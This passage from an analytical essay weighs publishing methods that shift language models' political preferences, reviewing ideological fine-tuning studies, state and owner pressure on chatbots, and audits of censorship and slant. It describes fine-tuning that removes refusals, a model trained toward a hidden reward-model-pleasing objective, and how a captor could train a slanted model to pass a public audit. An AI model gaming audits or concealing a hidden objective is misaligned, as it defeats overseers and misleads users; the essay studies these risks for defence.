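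The original GPT-3.5 declined 92.55% of the time, compared with 0.42% for the left-leaning version and 1.66% for the right-leaning version. For the small Llama model, the rate fell from 55.02% to 3.54% in the left-leaning version and 12.56% in the right-leaning version. A developer's neutrality training therefore seems to be a weak obstacle to anyone who can train the model further.

Giving a model one particular set of views is harder. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) tried to do this for five positions in American politics: progressive left, left-wing, centre, right-wing and conservative right. They collected statements by 447 politicians and placed each politician on the scale based on the bills he or she had co-sponsored. They used GPT-4o to turn the statements into between 2,093 and 6,843 question-and-answer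 pairs for each position. The training data also included ranked statements, sentences from party manifestos with gaps to fill, and bills from Congress whose policy areas and subjects the model had to identify.

They trained Phi-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B first towards a broad ideological side and then towards a specific position. They compressed the models and used LoRA so that the training fit on an Nvidia T4 chip with 16 gigabytes of memory, an eighth of what standard training of Llama-3-8B would need.

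The training separated the broad camps well. When the researchers only told the original models which position to adopt, the progressive-left and centre versions were 2.44 points apart on the Political Compass, a questionnaire scored from −10 to 10. Training widened the gap to 7.38. Neighbouring positions stayed much closer together. On the economic axis, the two right-leaning positions ended 1.9 points apart and the two left-leaning ones 1.0, and both gaps could be due to chance.

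In another test, the models decided whether to co-sponsor 1,000 real bills. Paschalides and colleagues scored the models on the same scale as members of Congress, from 0 for the far left to 1 for the far right. Real progressive-left politicians averaged 0.11. The original models, which were only told to take that position, scored between 0.11 and 0.15, while the retrained ones scored between 0.23 and 0.26, so the training moved them away from the politicians they were meant to resemble. The prompt named the party of each bill's sponsor, which probably helped the original models, since they could follow the party label.

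These results support the second premise more strongly for a captor who wants a model with a general ideological lean than for one who wants it to follow one faction's exact line and not that of its nearest rival.

### Political change from harmless-looking data

The training data in the 2024 and 2025 experiments was openly political. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, showed that it doesn't have to be. They wrote 200 questions about economics and three sets of answers in dry academic prose, with a right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced emphasis. The answers were factually defensible, stuck to economics and passed automatic moderation. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on each set through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, then asked the resulting models about other subjects, including criminal justice, health, education and taste in culture.

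A separate copy of GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The table gives the average change across ten subjects that didn't appear in the training data. Negative numbers are shifts to the right.

| Training data | Examples | Average shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.19 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.17 |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | −0.14 |
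| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | +0.13 |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | +0.15 |
| Right-leaning economics, mixed equally with general data | 200 plus general data | −0.02 |
| Left-leaning economics, mixed equally with general data | 200 plus general data | +0.10 |

A shift of 0.19 is nearly a fifth of the scale. The 50 pieces of workplace advice are perhaps the most striking case, because a company could easily train a model on such material with no political purpose. Mixing in general data nearly eliminated the right-leaning shift but left more than half of the left-leaning one. Graham and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4.1 already leans left, so right-leaning training has to work against that tendency.

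The researchers checked whether any training would have had the same effect. Training on questions about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, produced almost no shift. Training on balanced economics answers moved the model slightly to the right, by about 0.05 on average, so part of the right-leaning effect may come from the subject of economics rather than the slant of the answers. The judge's scores might also have been politically biased, so the researchers repeated the test with 159 questions that offered one left-leaning and one right-leaning option. The model chose the left-leaning option 84% of the time after left-leaning training, 60% after balanced training and 23% after right-leaning training.

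The shift also appeared on 1,506 Pew Research Center survey questions. Graham and colleagues scored each model by how closely its answers matched those of Democrats minus how closely they matched those of Republicans. The original model scored +0.047, the left-leaning economics model +0.072 and the right-leaning one +0.008. A model trained on 100 conversational answers from a country-music fan scored −0.058, which put it closer to Republicans. All of these models stayed within one percentage point of the original's 94.6% on a standard test of school mathematics, so a captor could make such changes without much loss of general ability.

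Training was also cheap. The six models in the main economics experiments used an average of about 183,000 tokens, which costs less than $5 at an assumed $25 per million. The workplace model used 28,124 tokens, which costs about 70 cents at the same rate.

The evidence is weaker outside GPT-4.1. When Graham and colleagues repeated the work on Gemma-3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, the left-leaning economics data moved it by +0.087 and the right-leaning data by only −0.039. The balanced data moved it by −0.060, further right than the right-leaning data did. On the questions with two options, the results were in the expected order. The sceptics can probably rely on the general finding that small datasets shift a model's politics, but not on the shift being the same size in different models.

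A captor would have a more practical worry about side effects. When asked open questions such as what it thought of Black people, the right-leaning economics model gave extreme answers 28% of the time, while the original model never did. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the left-leaning model argued that nonviolent movements often achieve only symbolic gains. A government that wants its official chatbot to build support for its economic policy presumably doesn't want it to promote race science or make the case for revolution. Cheap fine-tuning can shift a model's politics a long way, but these experiments give little reason to think that it shifts only the views the captor wants to change.

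This study is also awkward evidence that publication adds little, because a surprising demonstration that existing tools are enough teaches something to people who hadn't realised it. SFT was old by 2026, but the finding that fifty bland examples can pass a moderation filter and still instil an ideology was fairly new, and it would help someone trying to hide what they were doing. Graham and colleagues acknowledge this risk and judge the benefit to safety research to be greater.

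### China: rules, test questions and refusals

The behaviour of governments and companies shows what they found difficult in practice, whereas laboratory experiments show what is possible. China is the best-documented case of a state setting political requirements for chatbots. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system.

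The Measures do not specify how companies should achieve this. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the problem through steps such as further training of the model, and report it to the authorities. The regulators assumed that providers knew how to retrain their models.

A technical standard from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, set numerical thresholds for the political requirements. A provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and culture. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The 5% limit prevents a company from complying by having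 its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

In practice, the lists may be much longer. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2024 that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, along with 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. About half of the questions it would decline concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

The Chinese state already had the authority it needed, because no company can legally offer a chatbot to the public there without official approval. Companies seem to have had the basic techniques too. All of this was in place before February 2025, so none of it depended on utility control. But compliance still took effort. The *Financial Times* reported, also in July 2024, that one company in Hangzhou failed its first government test without a clear explanation and needed months to pass, a process an employee described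 as guessing and adjusting. The company seems mainly to have lacked a clear statement of what the state wanted, which a paper on training methods can't supply. Such a paper could have supplied a better way to check progress before the next official test, which is one of the things utility control offers.

### Grok: an owner with full authority

xAI had no regulator to satisfy. Its owner, Elon Musk, had complained publicly that Grok was too left-wing, and he could order any change he liked. Outsiders can follow some of what happened because xAI began publishing Grok's system prompt in May 2025, after the chatbot started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt.

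In early July, xAI added an instruction to Grok's prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler in public replies on X, and xAI removed the line. The *New York Times* later tested successive versions of the prompt on 41 political questions and reported that by 11 July the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of them, but to the left on about a third.

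This example gives the sceptics considerable support. Adding a sentence to a system prompt is simpler than any kind of training, costs nothing and takes effect at once. If an owner can change the politics of a chatbot with millions of users this way, a published training method seems almost irrelevant. xAI could change Grok's system prompt because it controlled Grok, which almost no one else did.

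However, the same episode is probably the best evidence against the second premise. Musk wrote that month that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt, and he blamed the underlying model's training data. xAI had SFT, RLHF, skilled engineers and one of the largest computing clusters in the world, yet its chatbot still swung between answers its owner thought too left-wing and answers that praised Hitler. xAI could change Grok's politics, but apparently not precisely. A method for doing so precisely would have been useful even to xAI. Whether utility control is such a method is unknown, because its only published test of retraining was on one small model.

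### The United States: pressure through contracts

The American government has mostly relied on its power as a customer. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should not favour. In December, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to put these principles into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

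Whether this counts as attempted capture is debatable. The order covers what the government buys rather than what companies offer the public, and its stated aim is neutrality. Critics reply that the government decides what is neutral, and that a company selling much the same model to everyone has a reason to adjust it for everyone. Either way, the order sets a condition for payment but contains no training method, leaving the engineering to the companies.

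In February 2026, the Defense Department wanted Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, to allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to give up its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the department moved to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

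The quarrel was about permitted uses, not political opinions, so it is only indirect evidence about ideological capture. Still, the department's difficulty was that it couldn't make a private company change its rules by asking, even with a vast budget and access to plenty of engineers, and a paper on preference editing would not have helped with that.

In all three cases, authority was the main factor, and the people who had it used methods that were already ordinary. This supports the first premise and much of the second. The exceptions were in Hangzhou and at xAI, where people could change a model but had trouble getting exactly the change they wanted.

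### Whose ability to get the knowledge counts

The argument so far assumes that captors would have the knowledge anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) call this "counterfactual possession" in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They accept that a publication does less harm if the attacker could have discovered the same thing without it, but they do not accept the excuse that another researcher would have published it.

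These deserve different treatment because researchers can do something about only one of them. Suppose that five university teams have each found a cheap way to give a model the politics of a chosen party. If the party's own engineers would find it within a month, the teams can't prevent this and achieve little by staying silent. If the engineers would never find it, each team may still decide that holding back is pointless because the other four will publish. When all five reason this way, they all publish, and the party gets a method it would otherwise have lacked. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore ask what rule the whole field should follow, rather than what difference one team makes if the others don't change what they do.

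The acceptable version of the argument is strong for a company like xAI, or a Chinese developer with its own research staff. Engineers who can train large models from scratch can also think of fine-tuning a model on a party's answers to a list of questions, whatever academics publish.

Rozado, Agiza and colleagues, and others who experimented with ideological fine-tuning published much of what makes capture cheap today. Nobody can withdraw those papers, so anyone deciding now whether to publish a similar method can fairly count them as knowledge that captors already have. But someone could have made the same argument about each of those papers when it appeared, by pointing to the ones before it. A field that accepts the argument every time will never find a paper worth withholding, however much the papers together help captors. This doesn't justify withholding the next paper, but it is a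 reason to judge it by a rule that would also have given sensible answers about the earlier ones.

### How small savings add up, and when they don't

A field-wide rule matters because small savings can add up. If twenty papers each cut the cost of capture by 10%, about 12% of the original cost would remain (0.9²⁰), even though each team could truthfully say that its own paper makes little difference.

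The sceptics have two good replies. The first is that the savings may overlap. If the twenty papers describe four different improvements, with five interchangeable papers on each, a captor needs only one paper from each group, and the remaining cost is 0.9⁴, or about 66% of the original. Experiments on ideological fine-tuning seem to overlap a lot. Several describe how to turn political text into questions and answers and train a small model on them, so a captor who has read one gains little from the others.

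The other reply is that the savings may fall on something that was never scarce. Let *t* be the share of the total cost that goes on technique, meaning the knowledge and computing needed to change the model. If the twenty papers reduce that part to 12% and leave everything else alone, the total that remains is

$$1 - 0.88\,t$$

If technique was half of the total cost, 56% of that cost remains, so the saving is large, but if it was 5%, almost 96% remains and the captor would hardly notice. The experiments and the three cases suggest that the true share for a government or a large company is closer to 5% than to half. The training runs cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars, while getting authority over a chatbot with millions of users takes a law, a large contract or ownership of a company worth billions.

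That estimate covers only the cost of changing a model's politics at all. Grok's owner could do that for free, but he struggled to do it without embarrassing side effects. Someone in his position already has the authority to change the model and spends relatively little on computing, so most of the remaining difficulty is lost quality and failed attempts. A paper that makes preference editing faster or cheaper would help him very little, but one that showed how to shift a large model's politics by a chosen amount without changing anything else could still help him a great deal.

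## The case that publication helps those who detect and reverse capture

People who want to expose ideological capture can read published research too, and few of them could produce it themselves. A newspaper that suspects a popular chatbot of favouring the governing party has no machine-learning laboratory, but its reporters could use published methods to measure the chatbot's preferences and compare them with those of other chatbots. Auditors could train test models with known political values and check whether their audits detect those values. If the captured model is open-weight, a university or a company could retrain it and release a repaired version.

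If these uses work, they offset some of the advantage that publication gives a captor, because an edit is less useful to the captor when others can find and undo it.

### Exchange rates between lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues looked for hidden preferences by calculating exchange rates, meaning how much of one good a model treats as equal to a given amount of another. They wrote outcomes with different quantities of the same good, such as human lives in a particular country, and used the fitted utility model to place each outcome on its scale of desirability. For each good X, they then fitted a curve to the utilities of different quantities N:

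$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln(N) + b_X$$

Since ln(1) is 0, b is the utility of a single unit. The slope a is how quickly utility rises with quantity, and the logarithm means that going from 10 lives to 20 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Setting the utilities of two goods equal gives the number of units of Y that match a given number of units of X:

$$N_Y = \exp\left(\frac{a_X \ln(N_X) + b_X - b_Y}{a_Y}\right)$$

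If both slopes are 1, and b is 2.3 for X and 0 for Y, then one unit of X is worth about 10 units of Y (e^2.3). If the slopes differ, the exchange rate changes with the quantity, so any single figure is a summary.

Under this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues say the model may deny such preferences between nationalities when asked directly, but they report no test of this. An auditor could use the same method to put thousands of choices to a model that claims to treat all citizens alike, and check whether it values one supporter of the governing party as much as several opposition voters.

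The meaning of the rates is less clear. In Arctotherium's summary of the GPT-4o results, the model valued Nigerian lives most, followed by Pakistani, Indian, Brazilian, Chinese, Japanese, Italian, French, German, British and American ones. This is almost exactly the order of the countries from poorest to richest per head. The questions ask which state of the world the model prefers, and news of lives saved in Nigeria might suggest that hospitals there are improving. The model could favour that news without treating a Nigerian life as worth more than an American one. An auditor who accuses a company of prejudice would need to distinguish between these two explanations, and can't do so from the rates alone.

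### Newer measurements and a serious criticism

The measuring method still produces consistent rankings on models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure on seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, with separate sets of outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst case.

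The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* uses the choices of current models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, to rank people, companies and countries. In one question, the model chooses which of two people it trusts more to do the right thing. The Center asks about each pair twice, once in each order, and converts the wins into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being chosen. It publishes the prompts, the choices and the model's brief reasons, so a reporter can check a surprising ranking pair by pair.

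Sometimes a direct question is enough to reveal a model's preference. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on a demonstration in which the non-profit CivAI asked 20 models ethical and political questions. Almost all of them named Mahatma Gandhi as their favourite person, but the latest Grok models always named Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok. Users may well want to know this, but it doesn't show that anyone trained Grok to favour Musk, because a model could pick up such a preference from text about its maker.

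Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, report a more serious problem for auditors, which is that a model's preferences can change with the task. They had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose between pairs from a list of 50 outcomes, either with no surrounding task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The rankings were similar overall, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. When writing school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death might occur. It did so for none of the regions when writing news articles or Reddit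 posts, or when it had no task.

The 2.47 doesn't apply directly to the ten-to-one figures from 2025, because Trhlik and colleagues divide one utility by another, while Mazeika and colleagues compare quantities. A ratio of utilities also becomes very large when the lower one is close to zero, which probably exaggerates the most extreme shifts. The finding still matters for anyone auditing a captured model, because the 2025 method presents its questions without a surrounding task, and the models' answers in that condition were the second most unusual of the five conditions tested. An auditor checking whether a history tutor flatters the government should put the choices inside history lessons.

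### Audits of censorship

Auditing a model for political censorship doesn't require measuring its utilities. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models from several countries about political figures in different languages and counted refusals. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about figures from elsewhere. But a refusal isn't always censorship, since some replies counted as refusals only said that the model didn't know the person.

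Another innocent explanation is that some models are cautious about everything. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) sets out a design that controls for this, with four Chinese models, four American ones, and 58 political and 58 non-political harmful requests of matched severity. For example, if the Chinese models refused 70% of the political requests and 50% of the others, while the American models refused 40% and 45%, the political gap would be 20 points for the Chinese models and −5 for the American ones, a difference of 25 points. General caution raises both of a model's refusal rates equally, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. With only eight models, though, there are 70 ways to label four of them Chinese, so even the most extreme possible result would come up by chance once in 70 times.

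Counting refusals also misses censorship in the answers a model does give. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audits DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before replying. Through the company's official service, R1 refused few questions outright, but its replies often left out or altered sensitive material that appeared in its reasoning, especially when the question mentioned the Chinese government or used language that might mobilise people. An auditor who sees only another model's final reply would have no reasoning to compare it with.

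### Audits of political slant

Developers also test their own models for political slant. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec et al., 2026) describes tests by OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's test has five measures, including political refusals and uneven coverage of the two sides. Anthropic's compares replies to paired political requests across several companies' models. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed any sign of political bias.

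Outsiders have found much more, partly because they looked only at contested topics. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models identical requests about matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. They scored each pair of replies first on whether the framing and tone were similar, and second on whether the replies were helpful. A model that hedges about every subject does well on the first score and badly on the second, while one that readily writes propaganda for either side does the reverse.

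| Model | Consistent framing | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

These percentages are averages of three-point ratings, so 38.0% doesn't mean that 62% of GPT-5.5's replies were biased. GPT-5.5 was also the judge, although Phan and colleagues report that other judges ranked the models in the same order. The test can catch slant that no single reply reveals, such as a harsher essay on one religion than on another.

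An experiment by Bućan and colleagues shows why auditors need to test the product that people use. The researchers gave seven models 12 ideological system prompts and a neutral baseline, and collected 63,700 answers to a political questionnaire. The prompt explained about 88% of the variation on economic questions and 93% on social ones, while the choice of model explained less than 3%. The prompt's share is high partly because the researchers chose prompts that covered the political spectrum. But the models followed them, so a company could capture a chatbot through its system prompt and leave the underlying model unchanged. An auditor who bought access to that model and wrote a fresh prompt would find nothing wrong.

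### Test models with known values

An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the model may be clean or the audit may be too weak to detect capture. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody has captured a model, and the audit wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If the audit catches 90% of captured models, a negative result lowers the chance of capture to under 3%. If it catches only 30%, the chance is still about 16%. To learn how many captured models their audit catches, auditors need to test it on models in which somebody else has planted and documented hidden values.

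In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed the rating models used in RLHF would score highly, even when that didn't help the user. They then gave it to four teams without telling them the objective. Three teams could examine the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its replies, and it failed. This is weak evidence, because only one team had such limited access and the objective wasn't political, but a newspaper or university auditing a closed chatbot would have the same limited access.

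Researchers can also control how strong an implanted preference is. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) summarises a model's attitude to risk as a single number. Fine-tuning an open-weight model towards a chosen number produced choices that closely matched it. Auditors could do the same with political preferences, training a series of models from barely edited to openly partisan to find the weakest edit their audit detects.

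Utility control is fairly well suited to making test models for auditors, who would know from its graded targets how strongly each preference was supposed to change. But such models might make an audit look more effective than it is. They learn their values from paired choices, and an audit based on paired choices is probably the most likely to detect those values. A model that a captor trained on history essays might pass the same audit. Auditors would need test models made by several methods, including the ordinary fine-tuning that a captor is more likely to use.

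### Retraining a captured model

In February 2025, Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, retrained DeepSeek's R1, a censored open-weight model that avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Perplexity trained it on questions and answers covering about 300 censored topics and released the result as R1 1776. The company reported that the new model answered questions on those topics and did about as well as the original on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

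Perplexity may have hidden some of the censorship rather than removed it. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager and colleagues (2025) examined a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters. The standard form answered freely, but some replies followed the Chinese Communist Party's line again after the model was compressed, which means storing each parameter less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper machines. Anyone who repairs a captured model should therefore audit the versions that people will run.

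Phan and colleagues tried to correct a general slant, not just refusals. They retrained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight Chinese model, on roughly 500 prompts for each of their two measures, rewarding balanced framing and helpful answers. Its score for consistent framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%, both higher than any commercial model they tested. As far as is known, nobody had deliberately captured this model, so the result shows that a small amount of training can correct a slant, but not that it would work on a model that a captor had trained to resist correction.

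The training also changed preferences that it hadn't targeted. Phan and colleagues used the exchange-rate method to compare how much the model valued the lives of people of different races, religions and political views, and the lives of public figures. In all four categories, the average distance from equal valuation, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell by 24% to 67%. These results are hard to reconcile with the conclusion in the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Research Roundup* (2026) that training can reduce political bias without changing what a model believes. If exchange rates measure a model's values, as the Center claimed in earlier work, the training changed those values.

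### Whether a fix exists, costs little and spreads

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that defensive knowledge protects people only if an effective fix exists, defenders can afford it, and it reaches those at risk. Software flaws often meet these conditions, since a company can usually write a correction within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Flaws in physical locks are often harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

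Shevlane and Dafoe expect misuse of AI to resemble the locks more than the software, because it often exploits useful social habits. They give the example of criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice by phone. People can't easily stop recognising colleagues by their voices. Relying on a chatbot that is right about train times and tax forms is a similar habit, and warning people that the chatbot may be wrong about the governing party probably won't break the habit.

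A captured open-weight model meets the first two conditions reasonably well, since others can retrain it at low cost. Spreading the repaired version is much harder. A software maker normally wants to fix a security flaw and controls the updates, but when a company captures its own chatbot, only that company can update every user's copy. R1 1776 did not change DeepSeek's own app, whose users would have had to hear about R1 1776 and switch to it.

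Outsiders can't fix a closed model themselves, but they can publish what they found and hope that customers, journalists or courts put pressure on the company. This can work, as xAI's retreat over Grok's praise of Hitler suggests. It works less well where the government controls the press and decides which chatbots people may use, and in those places the government is often the captor.

### Training a model to pass the audit

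Shevlane and Dafoe also warn about detectors. A University of Washington team built Grover, which generates fake news articles, and a system to detect its output. When the team filtered out the articles the detector recognised, the rest were harder to detect unless the team retrained the detector on many such articles.

A captor could use a public audit as a filter, testing many edited models and keeping one that passes. If one edited model in ten passes by luck, a captor who makes thirty has a 96% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.9³⁰). At $100 per training run, all thirty would cost $3,000. Publishing the audit makes this possible even if nobody publishes editing methods.

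Utility control is a more direct way to cheat, because it trains on the same kind of lettered question that the audit uses. The wording has also become something of a standard, and Ajayi and colleagues reused it almost exactly in 2026. A developer with a captured model could therefore run utility control on it with a simulated citizens' assembly as the target. The training would move the model's lettered answers towards the public's, while the penalty on side effects would protect the rest of its behaviour, including its slanted essays and history lessons. The finished model might pass the audit as an average citizen and still praise the party elsewhere.

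Nobody appears to have tried cheating on the audit this way, and it would fail if the new preferences spread to the model's other answers. Mazeika and colleagues claim that their edits generalise widely, in which case a developer who cheats will partly undo the capture. If the edits don't generalise widely, cheating is easy, but utility control is also a poor way to capture a model.

Auditors can make cheating harder by varying how they ask questions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that forcing a choice between two options can distort answers and generalise poorly, and it offers a protocol with more choices. Auditors could also request essays on paired subjects and set choices inside ordinary tasks, which would force a developer to train for much more than one question format. They can also look inside the model. Marius argues in a forum post that general tools for understanding neural networks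 favour defenders, though studies of a single phenomenon do so less. These tools require access to the model's parameters, which a captor with a closed model has no reason to grant.

### Which uses need the editing recipe

To measure a model's preferences, auditors need only the measurement methods in *Utility Engineering*, and often not even those. They can count refusals, compare paired essays or calculate exchange rates without knowing how to change a preference. Knowing the editing method might still help them guess how a developer would cheat, but for that they need to know which questions the training uses and don't need working code.

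The most telling evidence on repairing a captured model comes from the Center for AI Safety. Three people who worked on *Utility Engineering* also worked on the 2026 attempt to reduce Qwen's political slant. They trained the model by a different method, rewarding balance and helpfulness, and took from the earlier paper only its ways of measuring the result. Perplexity used questions and answers for its repair. Utility control could restore a model's earlier preferences if somebody had recorded them before the capture, but anyone who still has the earlier open-weight model can use that instead.

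Building test models requires a way to implant values. Ordinary fine-tuning is enough for a pass-or-fail test, and Anthropic used its own training methods for the blind audit. Utility control would be most useful to auditors who want to know how small a political edit they can detect, because it lets them set the size of each change. This is a defensive use of the recipe, but only the teams building test models would need it, while the measurements are useful to anyone with a chatbot account.

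## The case for publishing selectively

A research team can decide separately who gets each part of its work and when. Most auditors need only the measuring half of Mazeika and colleagues' method, so publishing that half and withholding the editing half is an appealing option.

### What a team can release, and who can use it

If a team found a cheap way to make a chatbot more sympathetic to trade unions, it could publish only the idea, or add results such as how much the chatbot's answers changed and on which questions. A detailed recipe would let a competent reader repeat the work, and releasing the data and code would save that reader from collecting examples and writing the program. If the team also released the trained weights (the finished chatbot's parameters), anyone with a suitable computer could run the chatbot the same day.

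Shevlane and Dafoe argue that each part of a release helps different people. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use what the team releases but not to have produced it themselves. A strong scientific idea mostly helps good researchers who were close to finding it themselves. Code mostly helps weaker programmers, since a strong one can rebuild it from the paper. Weights mostly help people who can't afford to train the model.

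What to withhold therefore depends on whom the team is worried about. Withholding code would hardly slow a state agency with its own machine-learning department, though it might stop a small party with only one programmer. It would also stop a newspaper in the same position. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that teams could put extra work into tools for defenders and publish those first, but they warn that a paper without code often prompts somebody else to write it.

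### GPT-2 and Grover

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually plausible text for its time, but withheld the trained weights of the larger versions. The company feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It decided to release the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, responsible disclosure means telling a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public.

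Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same, which would make partial publication futile. Gokaslan also complained to Shevlane and Dafoe that OpenAI was delaying publication for several months, when the delay for a software flaw is often about one month.

The students showed that withheld weights don't stay exclusive for long once the method is public. But two machine-learning students at a leading university are not typical of people who post fake reviews, so their success doesn't show that the delay was useless against everyone. A spammer who couldn't rebuild GPT-2 himself had to wait until someone else did, and the students ended that wait by publishing their copy.

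The University of Washington team behind Grover, a model that generates fake news articles, withheld much less. It published the paper with the dataset and the code for building the model. For some months it gave the larger model weights only to researchers who asked by email, then released those too. The team reasoned that malicious actors could easily build their own model, and that defenders needed to study the threat. The email rule gave researchers a head start on the general public, but since the code was already public, it could only hold back people who lacked the money or skill to train a copy.

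We can't tell from either episode how much misuse the delay prevented, since nobody can count the disinformation campaigns that didn't happen. We can learn more about how people argued. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, called CTRL, he said that such models did carry dangers and that this was a reason for openness. He could have been right the second time, but if he favoured openness whether or not the models were dangerous, the danger can't have decided his position.

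Others objected in 2019 that GPT-2's text was too hard to direct to be useful for disinformation. Grover and CTRL soon reduced this problem by letting users specify details such as a headline. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that researchers should judge a paper by the methods likely to develop from it, not by the weaknesses of the first version. This is a reason not to be too reassured that utility control has only been tried on one small model.

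### Delay needs something to happen in the meantime

Delaying publication of a software flaw makes sense because the maker can use the time to write a patch. Delay makes less sense for some pathogen research. There is still no vaccine for HIV after decades of work, and if a biologist waited a year to publish how to make a virus that is as hard to vaccinate against, the public would probably be no safer for the wait.

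Ideological capture falls between these cases. Auditors could use a delay in publication to build and test an audit. But only the owner can repair a closed chatbot, and the owner may be the one who captured it.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to work out when a head start is worth having. The model concerns the release of open-weight models, but the reasoning works for methods too. Suppose that a team gives a method to selected auditors now and to everyone after a time τ. The head start succeeds only if the auditors finish their defences before τ and before a captor finds the method independently. If auditors finish at an average rate of μ per year and captors discover the method at a rate of λ per year, each with a constant chance from day to day, the probability of success is

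$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

Suppose auditors need a year on average and get a six-month head start. Their chance of finishing before the captor has the method is 32% if the captor would also need a year to reinvent it, 8% if the captor would need a month, and 2% if a week. These inputs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. A delay achieves little when the method is easy to reinvent, however well the auditors use their time.

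Withholding can delay defenders more than sophisticated adversaries. In the baseline for Commey's model, these adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for something a developer has withheld, while defenders take about 1.43. After one year, 61% of the adversaries would have a substitute, compared with 50% of the defenders. But small-time misusers may have no other route, and withholding stops them almost completely. The baseline rates are assumptions rather than measurements, and each of the four release policies Commey compares is best under some inputs. So the model doesn't establish which policy is best, but it does show which quantities people would need to estimate to choose one.

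### The interpretability debate of 2023

AI safety researchers have already had a long argument about selective publication, though not over political control. In 2023, several people in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work on the inside, asked whether they should keep publishing their research. They feared that a better understanding of AI models would help developers make them more powerful, and so bring dangerous systems closer before anyone knew how to make them safe.

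Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan thought there was no general answer to whether researchers should publish. They proposed that researchers weigh how much a finding would help safety against how much it would help capabilities, show the riskier findings only to a few trusted people and organisations at first, and publish the rest widely. They had some evidence that the risk was real, since two papers on improving language models had named an interpretability study by Anthropic as a core motivation.

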